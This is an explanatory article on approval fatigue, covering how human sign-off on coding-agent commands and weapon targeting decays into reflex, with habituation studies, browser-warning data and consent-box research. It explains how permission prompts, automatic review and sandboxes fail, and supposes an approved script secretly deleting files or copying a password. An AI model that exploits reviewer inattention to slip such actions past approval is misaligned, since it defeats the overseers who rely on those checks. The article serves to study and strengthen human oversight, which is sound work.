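# Approval fatigue: how human sign-off on automated actions becomes reflex, and how to keep it real

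## What a sign-off is for and how it fails

Approval fatigue is the decline in the care people give to approval requests as the requests accumulate. It can arise wherever an automated system must wait for a person's agreement before it acts, as with software agents that run commands on a programmer's computer and weapons that an operator must release. A *sign-off* is the step in which an action is held until a person approves or rejects it. An *approval request* is the message, such as a prompt, dialog box or confirmation button, that presents one proposed action to that person.

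The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

### A command and a target

A developer asks a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands, to get an old project working again. The agent reads some files and proposes to run `python3 setup.py`. The software around the agent first checks the command against a set of rules, in the order given in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026). Deny rules block dangerous actions, then allow rules let low-risk actions through, and whatever remains goes to a person. No rule covers this command, so the agent stops and shows a *permission prompt*, a request for approval that an agent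 displays before it runs a command, changes a file or uses a service. The developer sees one line of text, presses approve, and the command runs.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that this command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The developer may therefore have approved deleting a folder or copying a password, and neither would necessarily leave a trace in the finished program.

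The other case is hypothetical and takes place in a military command post. Before the shift, a commander sets which kinds of target the system may propose and in what area. Software combines pictures from several sensors, matches a vehicle to one of those kinds and draws a frame around it on the operator's screen. The operator looks at the picture and perhaps at a confidence figure, but has no time to check the raw sensor data. The weapon fires only if the operator presses confirm. If the operator presses reject, the software moves on to the next candidate.

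The sequence is the same in both cases, but the developer may be able to restore a deleted folder from a backup, while nobody can undo a strike. The developer also wants the task finished while being the one who checks it, a double role that Mitchell and colleagues focus on. The operator checks on behalf of others, including whoever is in the vehicle.

### What the click is supposed to do

Policymakers who insist on a "human in the loop" (a person with some part in an automated decision) rarely say what that person should do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles, several of which are unrelated to making better decisions. The four main purposes of a sign-off are to catch errors, express consent or authority, assign responsibility and slow the process down.

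The obvious purpose of a sign-off is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to seize their tax refunds and wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44% when a person had reviewed the accusation. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much the reviewers helped, but a 44% error rate after human review is sobering by itself.

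The errors a reviewer can catch depend on where the sign-off happens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot spot a wrong argument in a single command, and someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Care at one checkpoint also does not guarantee care at another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative, but the results make it hard to argue that good code review makes up for careless approvals.

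A sign-off can also express consent or authority. The developer's click lends the agent the developer's right to change the machine, and the operator's click turns a software proposal into an act of the armed forces. Consent means little if the person doesn't know what they are agreeing to, which is the problem with approving `python3 setup.py`. It is also easy to read too much into consent, since someone who approves twenty file changes in a row may have wanted all of them or may just have wanted to dismiss the prompt. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, and to keep what an agent may technically do separate from what the user intended.

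A sign-off also assigns responsibility. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design standards from the US aviation regulator, requires the user to stay in command, partly because automation can fail and partly because the user is responsible for the task. By that reasoning, whoever is responsible for a task needs control over it. A badly designed sign-off gives a person the responsibility without the control. Crootof and colleagues argue that it is fair to hold a person responsible when they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The operator with one picture and a few seconds has the power to refuse but little of the rest. Someone who lacks these conditions becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop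 arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making scapegoats of the people in them.

Finally, a designer may require sign-off because people are slow. Regulators could blunt high-frequency trading, for example, by requiring a person to approve each trade. The delay would slow trading even if nobody read what they approved. But sign-offs also interrupt people. The FAA standard warns against automation that interrupts at busy or critical moments, and permission prompts tend to arrive in the middle of a task.

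One click can easily serve some of these purposes and fail the rest. Suppose the developer has answered sixty prompts since lunch and approves the next one in under a second, without reading it. The click can't catch errors, but the agent did wait for it, which added a little friction. The log now holds a name and a time, which may be all an auditor needs to assign responsibility. The agent has permission in the technical sense, though the developer's consent was hardly informed.

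A person can also be responsible for an automated action without making it safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes catapult launches from US aircraft carriers in which F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots nevertheless remain responsible. Kahn concludes that placing a human in front of a machine does not by itself reduce risk, and that the phrase "human in the loop" can create a false sense of security. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are there mainly as proof that somebody has done something about the automation. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, calls this kind of oversight ceremonial review and contrasts it with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions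 the evidence and the reasoning.

### Two errors and three rates

Of the four purposes, catching errors is the easiest to measure by counting. A reviewer can err by approving a harmful action or by rejecting a harmless one. In the command post, a harmful action would be a strike on the wrong vehicle. Three rates describe a reviewer's performance.

- The *base rate* is the share of harmful actions among all the actions put to the reviewer.
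- The *approval rate* is the share of all approval requests that the reviewer approves.
- The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions put to the reviewer that the reviewer rejects.

The table gives invented counts for two reviewers who each answer 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Harmful, approved | Harmful, rejected | Harmless, approved | Harmless, rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
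|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 0 | 10 | 970 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Hasty reviewer | 8 | 2 | 962 | 28 | 97% | 20% |

The approval rates are identical, and one reviewer is five times as good as the other at the job that matters. This is a matter of arithmetic. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of harmless actions that the reviewer rejects. Then

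approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

When harmful actions are rare, the approval rate barely changes whether or not a reviewer catches them. If *f* stays fixed, a reviewer who goes from catching none to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by exactly *b*, which here is one percentage point. Someone who approved all 1,000 requests without reading them would be right 990 times.

A reviewer who wants to catch more harmful actions will usually have to reject more harmless ones too. When the base rate is low, harmless actions soon make up most of the rejections. Even the careful reviewer in the table is wrong in two out of three rejections.

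Measuring the catch rate requires requests already known to be harmful, and these are scarce in ordinary work. The usual solution is a *planted request*, a harmless test item that looks harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind on the company's own coding agent. In each of 1,053 sessions with paid testers, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers rejected it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. This rate can't be calculated from the 97% approval rate that the company reports for its real users. The result warrants some caution because Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake.

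### What silence means

A sign-off in the strict sense is an *approve-first* arrangement, in which nothing happens until a person says yes. In a *veto* arrangement, the action goes ahead unless a person stops it. The two can look much alike while the reviewer is alert and at the desk. But if the operator of an automated weapon leaves the room, the weapon will not fire under an approve-first arrangement, whereas under a veto arrangement it will fire once the time to object runs out.

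Silence counts as a no when an action needs approval, and as a yes when the action goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. But people can be silent for many reasons that have nothing to do with agreement. In Michigan, MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many people did not monitor, and the seizures began when no answer came. A time limit can turn an approval arrangement into a veto arrangement without anyone noticing, for example if a request counts as approved after thirty seconds without an answer.

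Approval and monitoring also deteriorate in different ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Monitoring with a power to intervene avoids the delay but depends on vigilance, which fades. The FAA standard holds that users cannot stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it. A fatigued approver leaves a record of very fast approvals that an auditor can later examine, whereas a fatigued monitor's record looks the same as that of an attentive one who saw no reason to intervene.

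### Fatigue without a cause

Several different things can make a person stop reading.

*Habituation* is a weaker response to a repeated stimulus that tired senses or muscles do not explain. The developer can still see the fiftieth identical box but pays it less attention. A *habit* is a learned action that a familiar cue triggers without deliberation, such as pressing Enter as soon as the box appears. *Tiredness* is a general loss of capacity after long effort, and rest relieves it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself. It needs no repetition, so an operator can defer to the software on the first target of the first day. Time pressure may also contribute, and Salerno and colleagues list it among the things that affect how closely practitioners look. People may also gamble that a request is harmless, which is not obviously foolish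 when 99 requests in 100 are.

Writers on AI agents use "approval fatigue" for all of this, and some of them use it to imply a particular cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links it to decision fatigue, while *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes reflexive clicking, which is closer to habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions only that people stop paying close attention. It is safest to use the term this last way, for a decline in care as requests accumulate, and to leave the cause open until someone has investigated it. The word "fatigue" may lead readers to assume that a break would help, but a break may not change a habit.

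Defining approval fatigue by its outcome also helps us avoid using the term to explain too much. In Anthropic's test, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. That decline fits the definition. But people missed about 83% even early in the session, when they had seen few prompts, and something else must explain most of those misses. The testers may have brought habits with them, been unable to interpret the prompts, or not cared about a test project.

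People tired of approval requests look for ways to receive fewer. *Blanket approval* is one decision that approves a whole class of later actions, or all of them, unseen. In *automatic review*, a model or program decides in the person's place whether each action may run. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026. A *sandbox* is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, so that fewer of its actions need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that always-allow settings silently widen what the agent can touch, and that a sandbox protects only if it is configured correctly.

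Someone setting up or judging a sign-off can start by predicting how soon approval is likely to become reflex, based on how often requests come and how alike they look. The next step is to count how many requests a person can really review in a day. This should come before any work on wording, because better wording doesn't help if nobody has time to read the request. Then they can design the requests that remain, and decide which decisions to delegate to a rule, a program or a sandbox and which must stay with a person. The last step is to test the result with planted requests, and to keep testing after the reviewers have got used to the job.

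## Predicting how soon approval becomes reflex

The frequency and similarity of approval requests help predict how soon approval becomes reflex, because both affect habituation. Researchers have studied habituation for decades, mostly in simple reflexes such as startling or turning the head. Judging a shell command is far more complicated, so their findings can't be used to predict the day a reviewer will stop reading. But they do suggest what speeds or slows the decline in attention, and a group based mainly at Brigham Young University has tested some of these effects on computer security warnings.

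### Properties of habituation

When a bell rings near a cat, the cat may turn its head towards the sound. If the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less far and less often. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn once more. Davis and Egger use this example in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* to explain why habituation means the cat has learned to ignore this particular bell, not that its ears are dulled or its muscles tired. The bell still causes the same electrical activity at the first relay of the hearing pathway, and a different stimulus can still produce a full turn of the head.

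In 1966 the researchers Thompson and Spencer listed nine properties of habituation that hold across many species. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008), in *Habituation Revisited*, brought the list up to date. Rankin and colleagues made substantial changes to only a few entries, but added a tenth on long-term habituation. As Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) summarise it in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, some patterns of repetition cause effects that last for hours, days or weeks. These entries from the original list matter most for sign-offs:

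- The response falls quickly at first, then more slowly as the repetitions continue.
- It tends to recover if the stimulus stays away for a while.
- After several rounds of repetition and rest, each new decline comes faster.
- Weak stimuli and frequent stimuli produce a faster decline. A very strong stimulus may produce hardly any.
- The decline spreads to similar stimuli.
- A different stimulus, usually a strong one, brings the old response back. This effect also wears off with repetition.

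Permission prompts fare badly on most of these counts. They appear often, are usually small and plain, and look much alike. A developer who no longer notices requests to read a file will probably also pay less attention to a request to delete one if both appear in the same kind of box.

Experiments on animals' startle reflexes cast doubt on spacing out requests as an easy remedy. The reflex declined quickly when sounds came close together, but when researchers then tested all the animals at the same interval, those that had heard widely spaced sounds startled less. Similarly, louder sounds led to a slower decline during the repetitions but a larger one in the later test. Davis and Egger take this to mean that the drop seen during repetition is separate from the underlying learning. By analogy, a team that spaces out its prompts or makes them louder could get more attention this week and less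 next month. Animal startle reflexes are weak evidence about developers, so this is only a reason to measure such a change after several weeks as well as on the first day.

Habituation can also depend on where it happened, according to *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021). If that holds for approval requests, a reviewer who has stopped noticing them at her own desk may still look attentive in a training room.

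### Security warnings in a brain scanner

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to look for habituation to security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. The researchers also designed "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown. People habituated less to these, both in brain imaging and in a separate experiment that tracked the mouse cursor.

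A single session can't show what happens overnight, so Vance, Kirwan and colleagues followed people through a working week for *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017). *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reports the same experiment more fully. The researchers recruited 16 people and lost one to a scanner fault. The other 15 came in at the same time on five consecutive days and looked at 260 images a day for three seconds each while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day in the same form. Another twenty changed each time they appeared, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The remaining images showed ordinary software. Participants rated the severity of each warning, mainly to keep them engaged.

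On the first day, people's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in a warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen by about a fifth, to 7.35. It dropped by roughly 0.25 with each showing and rose by about 0.37 overnight, around half of the loss over a day's four showings. Attention to the changing warnings declined about a third more slowly within a day but didn't recover any better overnight. The brain images also showed partial recovery, but no significant recovery by the fifth day.

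*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people habituate less to warnings than to neutral images, since warnings are about danger. In one session, 22 people saw 20 warnings and 20 neutral software screenshots six times each, and said whether each image was common or uncommon in their experience. Warnings drew a stronger brain response in some frontal regions, including one that other research links to fear. But responses to warnings and neutral images declined at a similar rate, except in some visual areas, where the response to neutral images fell faster. The response to warnings was still falling at the sixth showing. So warnings seem to draw a stronger initial response in some regions without being much more resistant to repetition. The participants knew they were seeing mock-ups,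 which may have made the warnings less frightening than real ones.

This experiment also included a check for tiredness. Twenty screenshots appeared only once, scattered through the session. If people had simply been getting tired, their response to these new images should have weakened too. In almost every region, it stayed stronger than the response to the final showing of a repeated image.

### What a weaker signal says about judgement

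These results show that people process a repeated image less, or at least differently, but not that they judge it worse. A repeated warning in the scanner carried the same message each time, so by the fourth showing participants had little left to learn from it and could have rated its severity just as well while looking at it less. Kirwan and colleagues couldn't check for errors because their question had no correct answer. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that users may barely glance at a familiar warning and still act safely because they had already decided how to respond to it.

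The same decline is more dangerous with approval requests because the command changes each time, even though the box around it looks the same. A reviewer whose attention fades because the box is familiar may miss an unfamiliar command.

The cause of the weaker signal is also unclear. Nerve cells may respond less for a while after they have been active, or the brain may respond less to what it expects. Kirwan and colleagues describe recent support for the second explanation, along with evidence that both contribute. If expectation contributes, a scan can't clearly distinguish someone who has stopped noticing requests from someone who has learned what they usually contain.

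Vance, Kirwan and colleagues went further in 2017, calling the root cause of habituation "an obligatory neurobiological response" rather than wilful carelessness. That is a reasonable description of how people look at a repeated picture, but participants had nothing to approve in the scanner, so it is a stretch to use it to explain why people approve things.

### Three weeks of app permissions

The second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* did give people something to approve. Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and asked students to download and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. Many were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but others would let the app delete the user's photos, charge purchases to their credit card, sell their browsing data or record from the microphone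 at any time. The researchers told students to refuse any app with one of these four permissions, and every student first had to pass a quiz on them. The researchers also told the students that somebody else ran the store, to make the danger seem real.

Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part on enough days to count. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The warning always looked the same for 55 of them and kept changing in appearance for the other 47. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the group with changing warnings refused 76%, and the group with standard warnings refused 55%, even though they had specifically learned to refuse these apps.

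Habituation isn't the only possible explanation. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so the students may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that installing risky apps was equally harmless in both groups. This is a good argument that the sameness of the standard warning caused some of the fall in refusals, and the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups at the end is a fair estimate of how much. Sameness doesn't explain why refusals also fell by 11 points among students whose warnings kept changing. Those students may have habituated more slowly, learned that nothing happens, or grown bored with the assignment.

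The statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted to these choices also gives a rough forecast. For standard warnings, leaving aside the effect of breaks, it comes to

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 2.08 − 0.027*n*,

where *p* is the chance that a student refuses a risky app and *n* is the number of warnings the student has already seen. The chance is 89% at the start, 75% after 36 warnings and 54% after 71, which is about how many a student saw in three weeks. With changing warnings the slope was less than half as steep.

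A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app. But this estimate is shaky because the published significance test is one-tailed, which checks for an effect in only one direction. The result would narrowly miss the conventional threshold on the more usual two-tailed test.

The same curve should not be used for a coding agent. The forecast from the app store is probably optimistic for most sign-offs, though nobody can say by how much. More than a third of the warnings in the experiment concerned risky apps, and the students knew exactly which four phrases to look for. A developer who answers sixty prompts a day gets through 71 in little more than a day, rarely meets a harmful one and has no such list. Developers may also catch far fewer harmful prompts from the start, as Anthropic's paid testers did when they missed most of the dangerous commands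 even early in a session. The decline may also be steeper when prompts come faster. Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, in which showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third.

### Four routes to the same click

Habituation is one of at least four ways a reviewer can end up approving a request without reading it. Habit and tiredness are two others. She may also have learned that requests are nearly always harmless and decided that reading them isn't worth the time.

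That last decision can be correct. Suppose that reading a request properly takes one minute and catches half of the harmful ones, and that each harmful action takes the reviewer a working day of 480 minutes to repair. If the base rate is *b*, reading saves an average of 240*b* minutes per request. At a base rate of 1%, that is 2.4 minutes, so reading saves more time than it takes. At 0.1%, it is about 15 seconds, and a reviewer who counts only her own time should skip the reading. The break-even point is a base rate of about 0.4%.

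The calculation changes when the damage is irreversible or falls on someone else, as it does for the operator of a weapon. It also depends on the reviewer knowing how often requests are harmful, which she can't reliably learn from experience if the harm leaves no trace. For example, a developer who unknowingly approved a script that copied her password will remember it as another harmless request.

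The table shows what each route predicts. The habituation row draws on the research above, except in the last column, because none of those experiments confronted people with the bad consequences of a wrong approval. That column and the rows for habit, expectation and tiredness are based on reasoning alone.

| Route | After a night's rest | After a change of appearance | After one bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
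| Habituation | Attention partly returns, then fades again | Attention returns, but less so if the changes become routine | Attention may return briefly |
| Habit | Little change while the cue stays the same | The click falters if the cue or the button has changed | The reviewer means to be careful, but the old click soon comes back |
| Expectation that requests are harmless | No change | No change, unless the new look suggests a different risk | Care increases, then fades as harmless requests build up |
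| Tiredness | Care largely returns | Little change | A short burst of care while she remains tired |

Designers therefore have to choose a change of appearance with a particular route to reflexive approval in mind. A new background colour may help with habituation, but it will do little about a habit if the approve button is still in the same place. Neither a new colour nor a moved button gives a reviewer any reason to think that requests have become more dangerous.

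### One reviewer over three months

A developer joins a team on a Monday. Her coding agent shows her sixty permission prompts a day, always in the same box. The details below are invented, but they show how far the four routes diverge over time.

On the first day, habituation would show up early. The reviewer would look closely at the first few prompts and less closely by mid-morning, though she would still notice a prompt box of a different shape at four o'clock. Tiredness wouldn't show up until late afternoon, when she would also be careless with her email and her colleagues' code. One day is probably too short to form a new habit, but she may have brought one from an earlier job, in which case she would press Enter on the first prompt.

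Sixty harmless prompts are weak evidence that later ones will be harmless too. If one action in ten were harmful, she would have only a 0.2% chance of seeing none that day, so she can rule out a rate that high. But if one in a hundred were harmful, she would still have a 55% chance of seeing none, so a careful reasoner would keep reading the prompts on Tuesday.

By the end of the week she has answered 300 prompts. If all of them were harmless, a 1% rate of harmful prompts begins to look doubtful, because it would produce such a week only about 5% of the time. Her expectation that the next prompt will be harmless is now reasonably well founded, provided she would have noticed any harm. That expectation lasts overnight, so she is as quick on Friday morning as she was on Thursday evening. If habituation were the cause instead, she would look a little more carefully each morning but lose that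 care sooner as the week went on. If she were merely tired, every morning would resemble Monday's, at least as long as she slept well. The first sign of habit might be a small slip on Friday, when she approves a command she had meant to reject and realises it a moment later.

After three months, she takes two weeks off. If tiredness was the problem, she comes back reading carefully and keeps doing so until the workload wears her down again. If she had habituated, she would also come back more attentive, but probably not for long, because habituation tends to return faster after each break and some of it may have lasted through her leave. A habit will probably have survived if she returns to the same desk and the same box. If an update has moved the approve button, she will hesitate or press the wrong thing for a few days.

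Her expectation will be as strong as when she left. Three months of harmless prompts, about 3,600 in all, make even a base rate of 0.1% look unlikely. But if the team installed a new version of the agent while she was away, that evidence may no longer apply. The approval box will look the same, so somebody has to tell her about the change.

A reviewer will probably follow several of these routes at once, and they can reinforce each other. When she pays less attention to the box, she approves faster, and each fast approval helps form a habit. Once she stops reading, she no longer sees the evidence that could correct her expectation.

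## Learning from browser warnings, app permissions and consent boxes

People have answered approval requests from browsers, phones and websites for decades, and researchers have counted millions of their answers. Field studies are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but most of the people in them had real tasks to finish and something of their own at risk.

### Warnings that stopped most people

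When a browser warns that a page may be dangerous, the user can leave or click through. Many security researchers used to assume that people clicked through almost every warning, largely because participants in laboratory studies did. Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this assumption in *Alice in Warningland*. They added code to Firefox and Chrome that recorded how users responded to 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The users had agreed to share such data with the browser makers.

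Malware warnings concern sites that try to install harmful software, and phishing warnings concern sites that trick people into giving away passwords. Both rely on a list of dangerous sites that has very few mistakes, so almost everyone who sees one of these warnings should leave. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has reached the right site. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the owner has just set up the site badly. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

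| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back in five of the six cases. Nearly all the sites flagged for malware or phishing were harmful, so the share of people who turned back is roughly the share of harmful visits the warning stopped, about 93% for Firefox's malware warning. The certificate figures can't be read this way, because those warnings are more often false alarms, and clicking through a false alarm does no harm.

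Laboratory studies of a similar Firefox certificate warning had found click-through rates of 55% to 80%. In one study, 46% of participants later said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

### Why the browsers differed

The 37-percentage-point gap between the two certificate warnings has several possible causes. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past the warning and Chrome users only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users got past theirs more often. People may decide once and then click as many times as necessary.

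The warning's appearance probably mattered more. Firefox's warning included a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted". When Google's engineers later showed some Chrome users a near-copy of it, those users clicked through less often than people who saw Chrome's own warning, but still more often than Firefox users. Chrome also gave users no way to click through to some important sites when their certificates failed, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 percentage points of the gap.

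Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose a user turns back from one faulty site and visits a second faulty site nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%. Her choice about each site is the same in both browsers. Anyone reading approval logs should therefore check how many approvals repeat an earlier answer.

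The Chrome data also show signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error, an unknown issuer, accounted for 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 82% of them. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. Users made about half of their decisions within 1.7 seconds for unknown issuers and within 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as consistent with warning fatigue, but they point out that a site with an unknown issuer triggers the warning every time, whereas an expired certificate on a familiar site comes as a surprise. People who had learned to expect the first warning but not the second would behave in much the same way.

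Some users were clearly paying attention. Firefox's final dialog had a pre-ticked box that made the exception permanent. Users unticked it 21% of the time, which suggests that they were willing to take the risk once but not to approve it for every later visit.

Technical skill didn't guarantee caution. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Windows users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings more often than Linux users did, so skill doesn't always make people bolder. Still, a team shouldn't assume that developers will approve carefully just because they understand computers.

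### Reasons for going ahead

Click counts record whether people went past a warning, but not why. In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings just after they had seen them. People gave many reasons for their choices, often about the site itself, such as that they trusted it. The researchers found no dominant problem, such as habituation, behind the failures of modern warnings.

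This is good evidence against blaming every click on fatigue. It is weaker evidence that fatigue plays no part, because people who click without thinking may give a sensible reason when asked. But the browser data also suggest that the site affects whether people click through. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied by week from 11% to 25%. Akhawe and Felt suspect the rate varied because Chrome also showed the warning when a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a dangerous one. Users who trusted the well-known site may not have believed the warning.

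Trust in a site can be a good or bad reason to continue past a warning. A person who gets a certificate warning from her own home router probably has more information about the router than the browser does. But her trust in a site she has used safely for years may be misplaced, because the site could have been hacked that morning.

In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley argued that people are often right to ignore security advice because following it can be a greater burden than the harm it prevents. He calculated that if users spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, that time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from phishing. He also argued that practically every certificate warning appeared to be a false alarm.

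The phishing calculation values spare time as if people could have sold it. It also uses current losses, which might be higher if nobody took any care.

Herley's argument fits the browser data fairly well. People usually obeyed the malware and phishing warnings, which were nearly always right, and were more likely to ignore the certificate warnings, which were often wrong. But his argument can't fully explain the data, because Firefox users also obeyed two-thirds of certificate warnings.

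### Permissions on the way to an app

In 2011, Android users who pressed "Download" on an app saw a list of everything it would be able to use, such as the camera or the call log. They could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 use their own phones. They asked the second group to install a coupon app, without mentioning security, and then asked what had been on the permissions page.

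Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess, four had looked at the list of permissions. Ten knew about the list but hadn't looked at it this time, and ten had never noticed it. In the online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, which is close to four in 24.

Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Another participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did. Both cases fit the definition of approval fatigue, and about 90% of apps showed a permission warning at the time. But fatigue can't explain why other people had never noticed the list. A designer who blames fatigue for all the inattention might reduce the number of prompts and still find that many users don't know what the prompts are for.

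Even people who read the list often misunderstood it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents answered three questions about permissions correctly. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". About 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card, while 35% knew that it let the app place calls. People who said they had looked at permissions got 30% of the answers right, compared with 19% for the rest.

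In the smaller group of Android users, 22 of the 25 read other people's reviews before installing the app, and six had at some point learned about permissions from reviews. Felt and colleagues suggest that the minority who understand permissions could protect everyone else by writing about them. A fifth of the group could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions, so the permission list had some effect.

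### Consent without reading

Licence agreements and cookie banners seek consent rather than warn of danger, and people read them even less than warnings. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

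For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms of service said that users would hand over their first-born child as payment and that the company could share their data with employers. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 93% agreed to them. Almost all of them missed the clauses about first-born children and data sharing.

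The habit of accepting licences may also carry over to other dialogs. In *Trained to accept* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested this by showing 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent request with varied wording and buttons. The more the dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept. Polite wording, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made them less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that years of compulsory licence dialogs have taught people to accept blindly.

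Some people may instead have refused because they understood the choice better, since a button that presents the decision as voluntary also makes it clear that refusing is allowed. But if people do carry the routine over, a reviewer could approve carelessly on her first day with an agent just because its prompt looks like boxes she has routinely dismissed.

The design of a cookie banner also affects how people respond. Utz and colleagues studied 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site over four months for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019). Visitors were most likely to respond to a banner at the lower left of the screen. They were also more willing to accept tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if websites strictly followed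 European principles of privacy by default and separate consent for each purpose.

In many countries, clicking "I agree" can create a contract even if the person hasn't read the terms, as long as they had a fair chance to. European rules on cookies are stricter. Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* (2026) reports that websites in Austria, for instance, may not use pre-ticked boxes or treat continued browsing as consent, and must make refusing as easy as accepting. But even a website that follows these rules will get clicks from people who just want the banner to go away.

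How much a click reveals about what someone wants depends on how people who want something else would have clicked. Suppose a share *a* of the people who want tracking click "accept", and a share *r* of the people who don't want it click "accept" anyway. Then

odds that a person who accepted wants tracking = odds before the click × *a*/*r*.

Suppose 30% of a website's visitors want tracking. If 95% of them click "accept" on a consent box, but so do 90% of the other visitors, a click raises the chance that a visitor wants tracking from 30% to only 31%. If just 10% of the others accept, the same click raises it to 80%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to sign-offs. When a reviewer approves harmful and harmless requests about equally often, her approval is almost no evidence that an action is safe.

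### Fewer, quieter and predicted prompts

Akhawe and Felt advised designers to estimate, before building a new system, how often it will show a warning. Browser and phone makers have since found several ways to interrupt people less. Chrome now remembers for about a week that a user has accepted a faulty certificate. In 2015, Google changed Android so that apps ask for sensitive permissions when they first need them, rather than all at once during installation. Users can then often tell from what they are doing why the app is asking.

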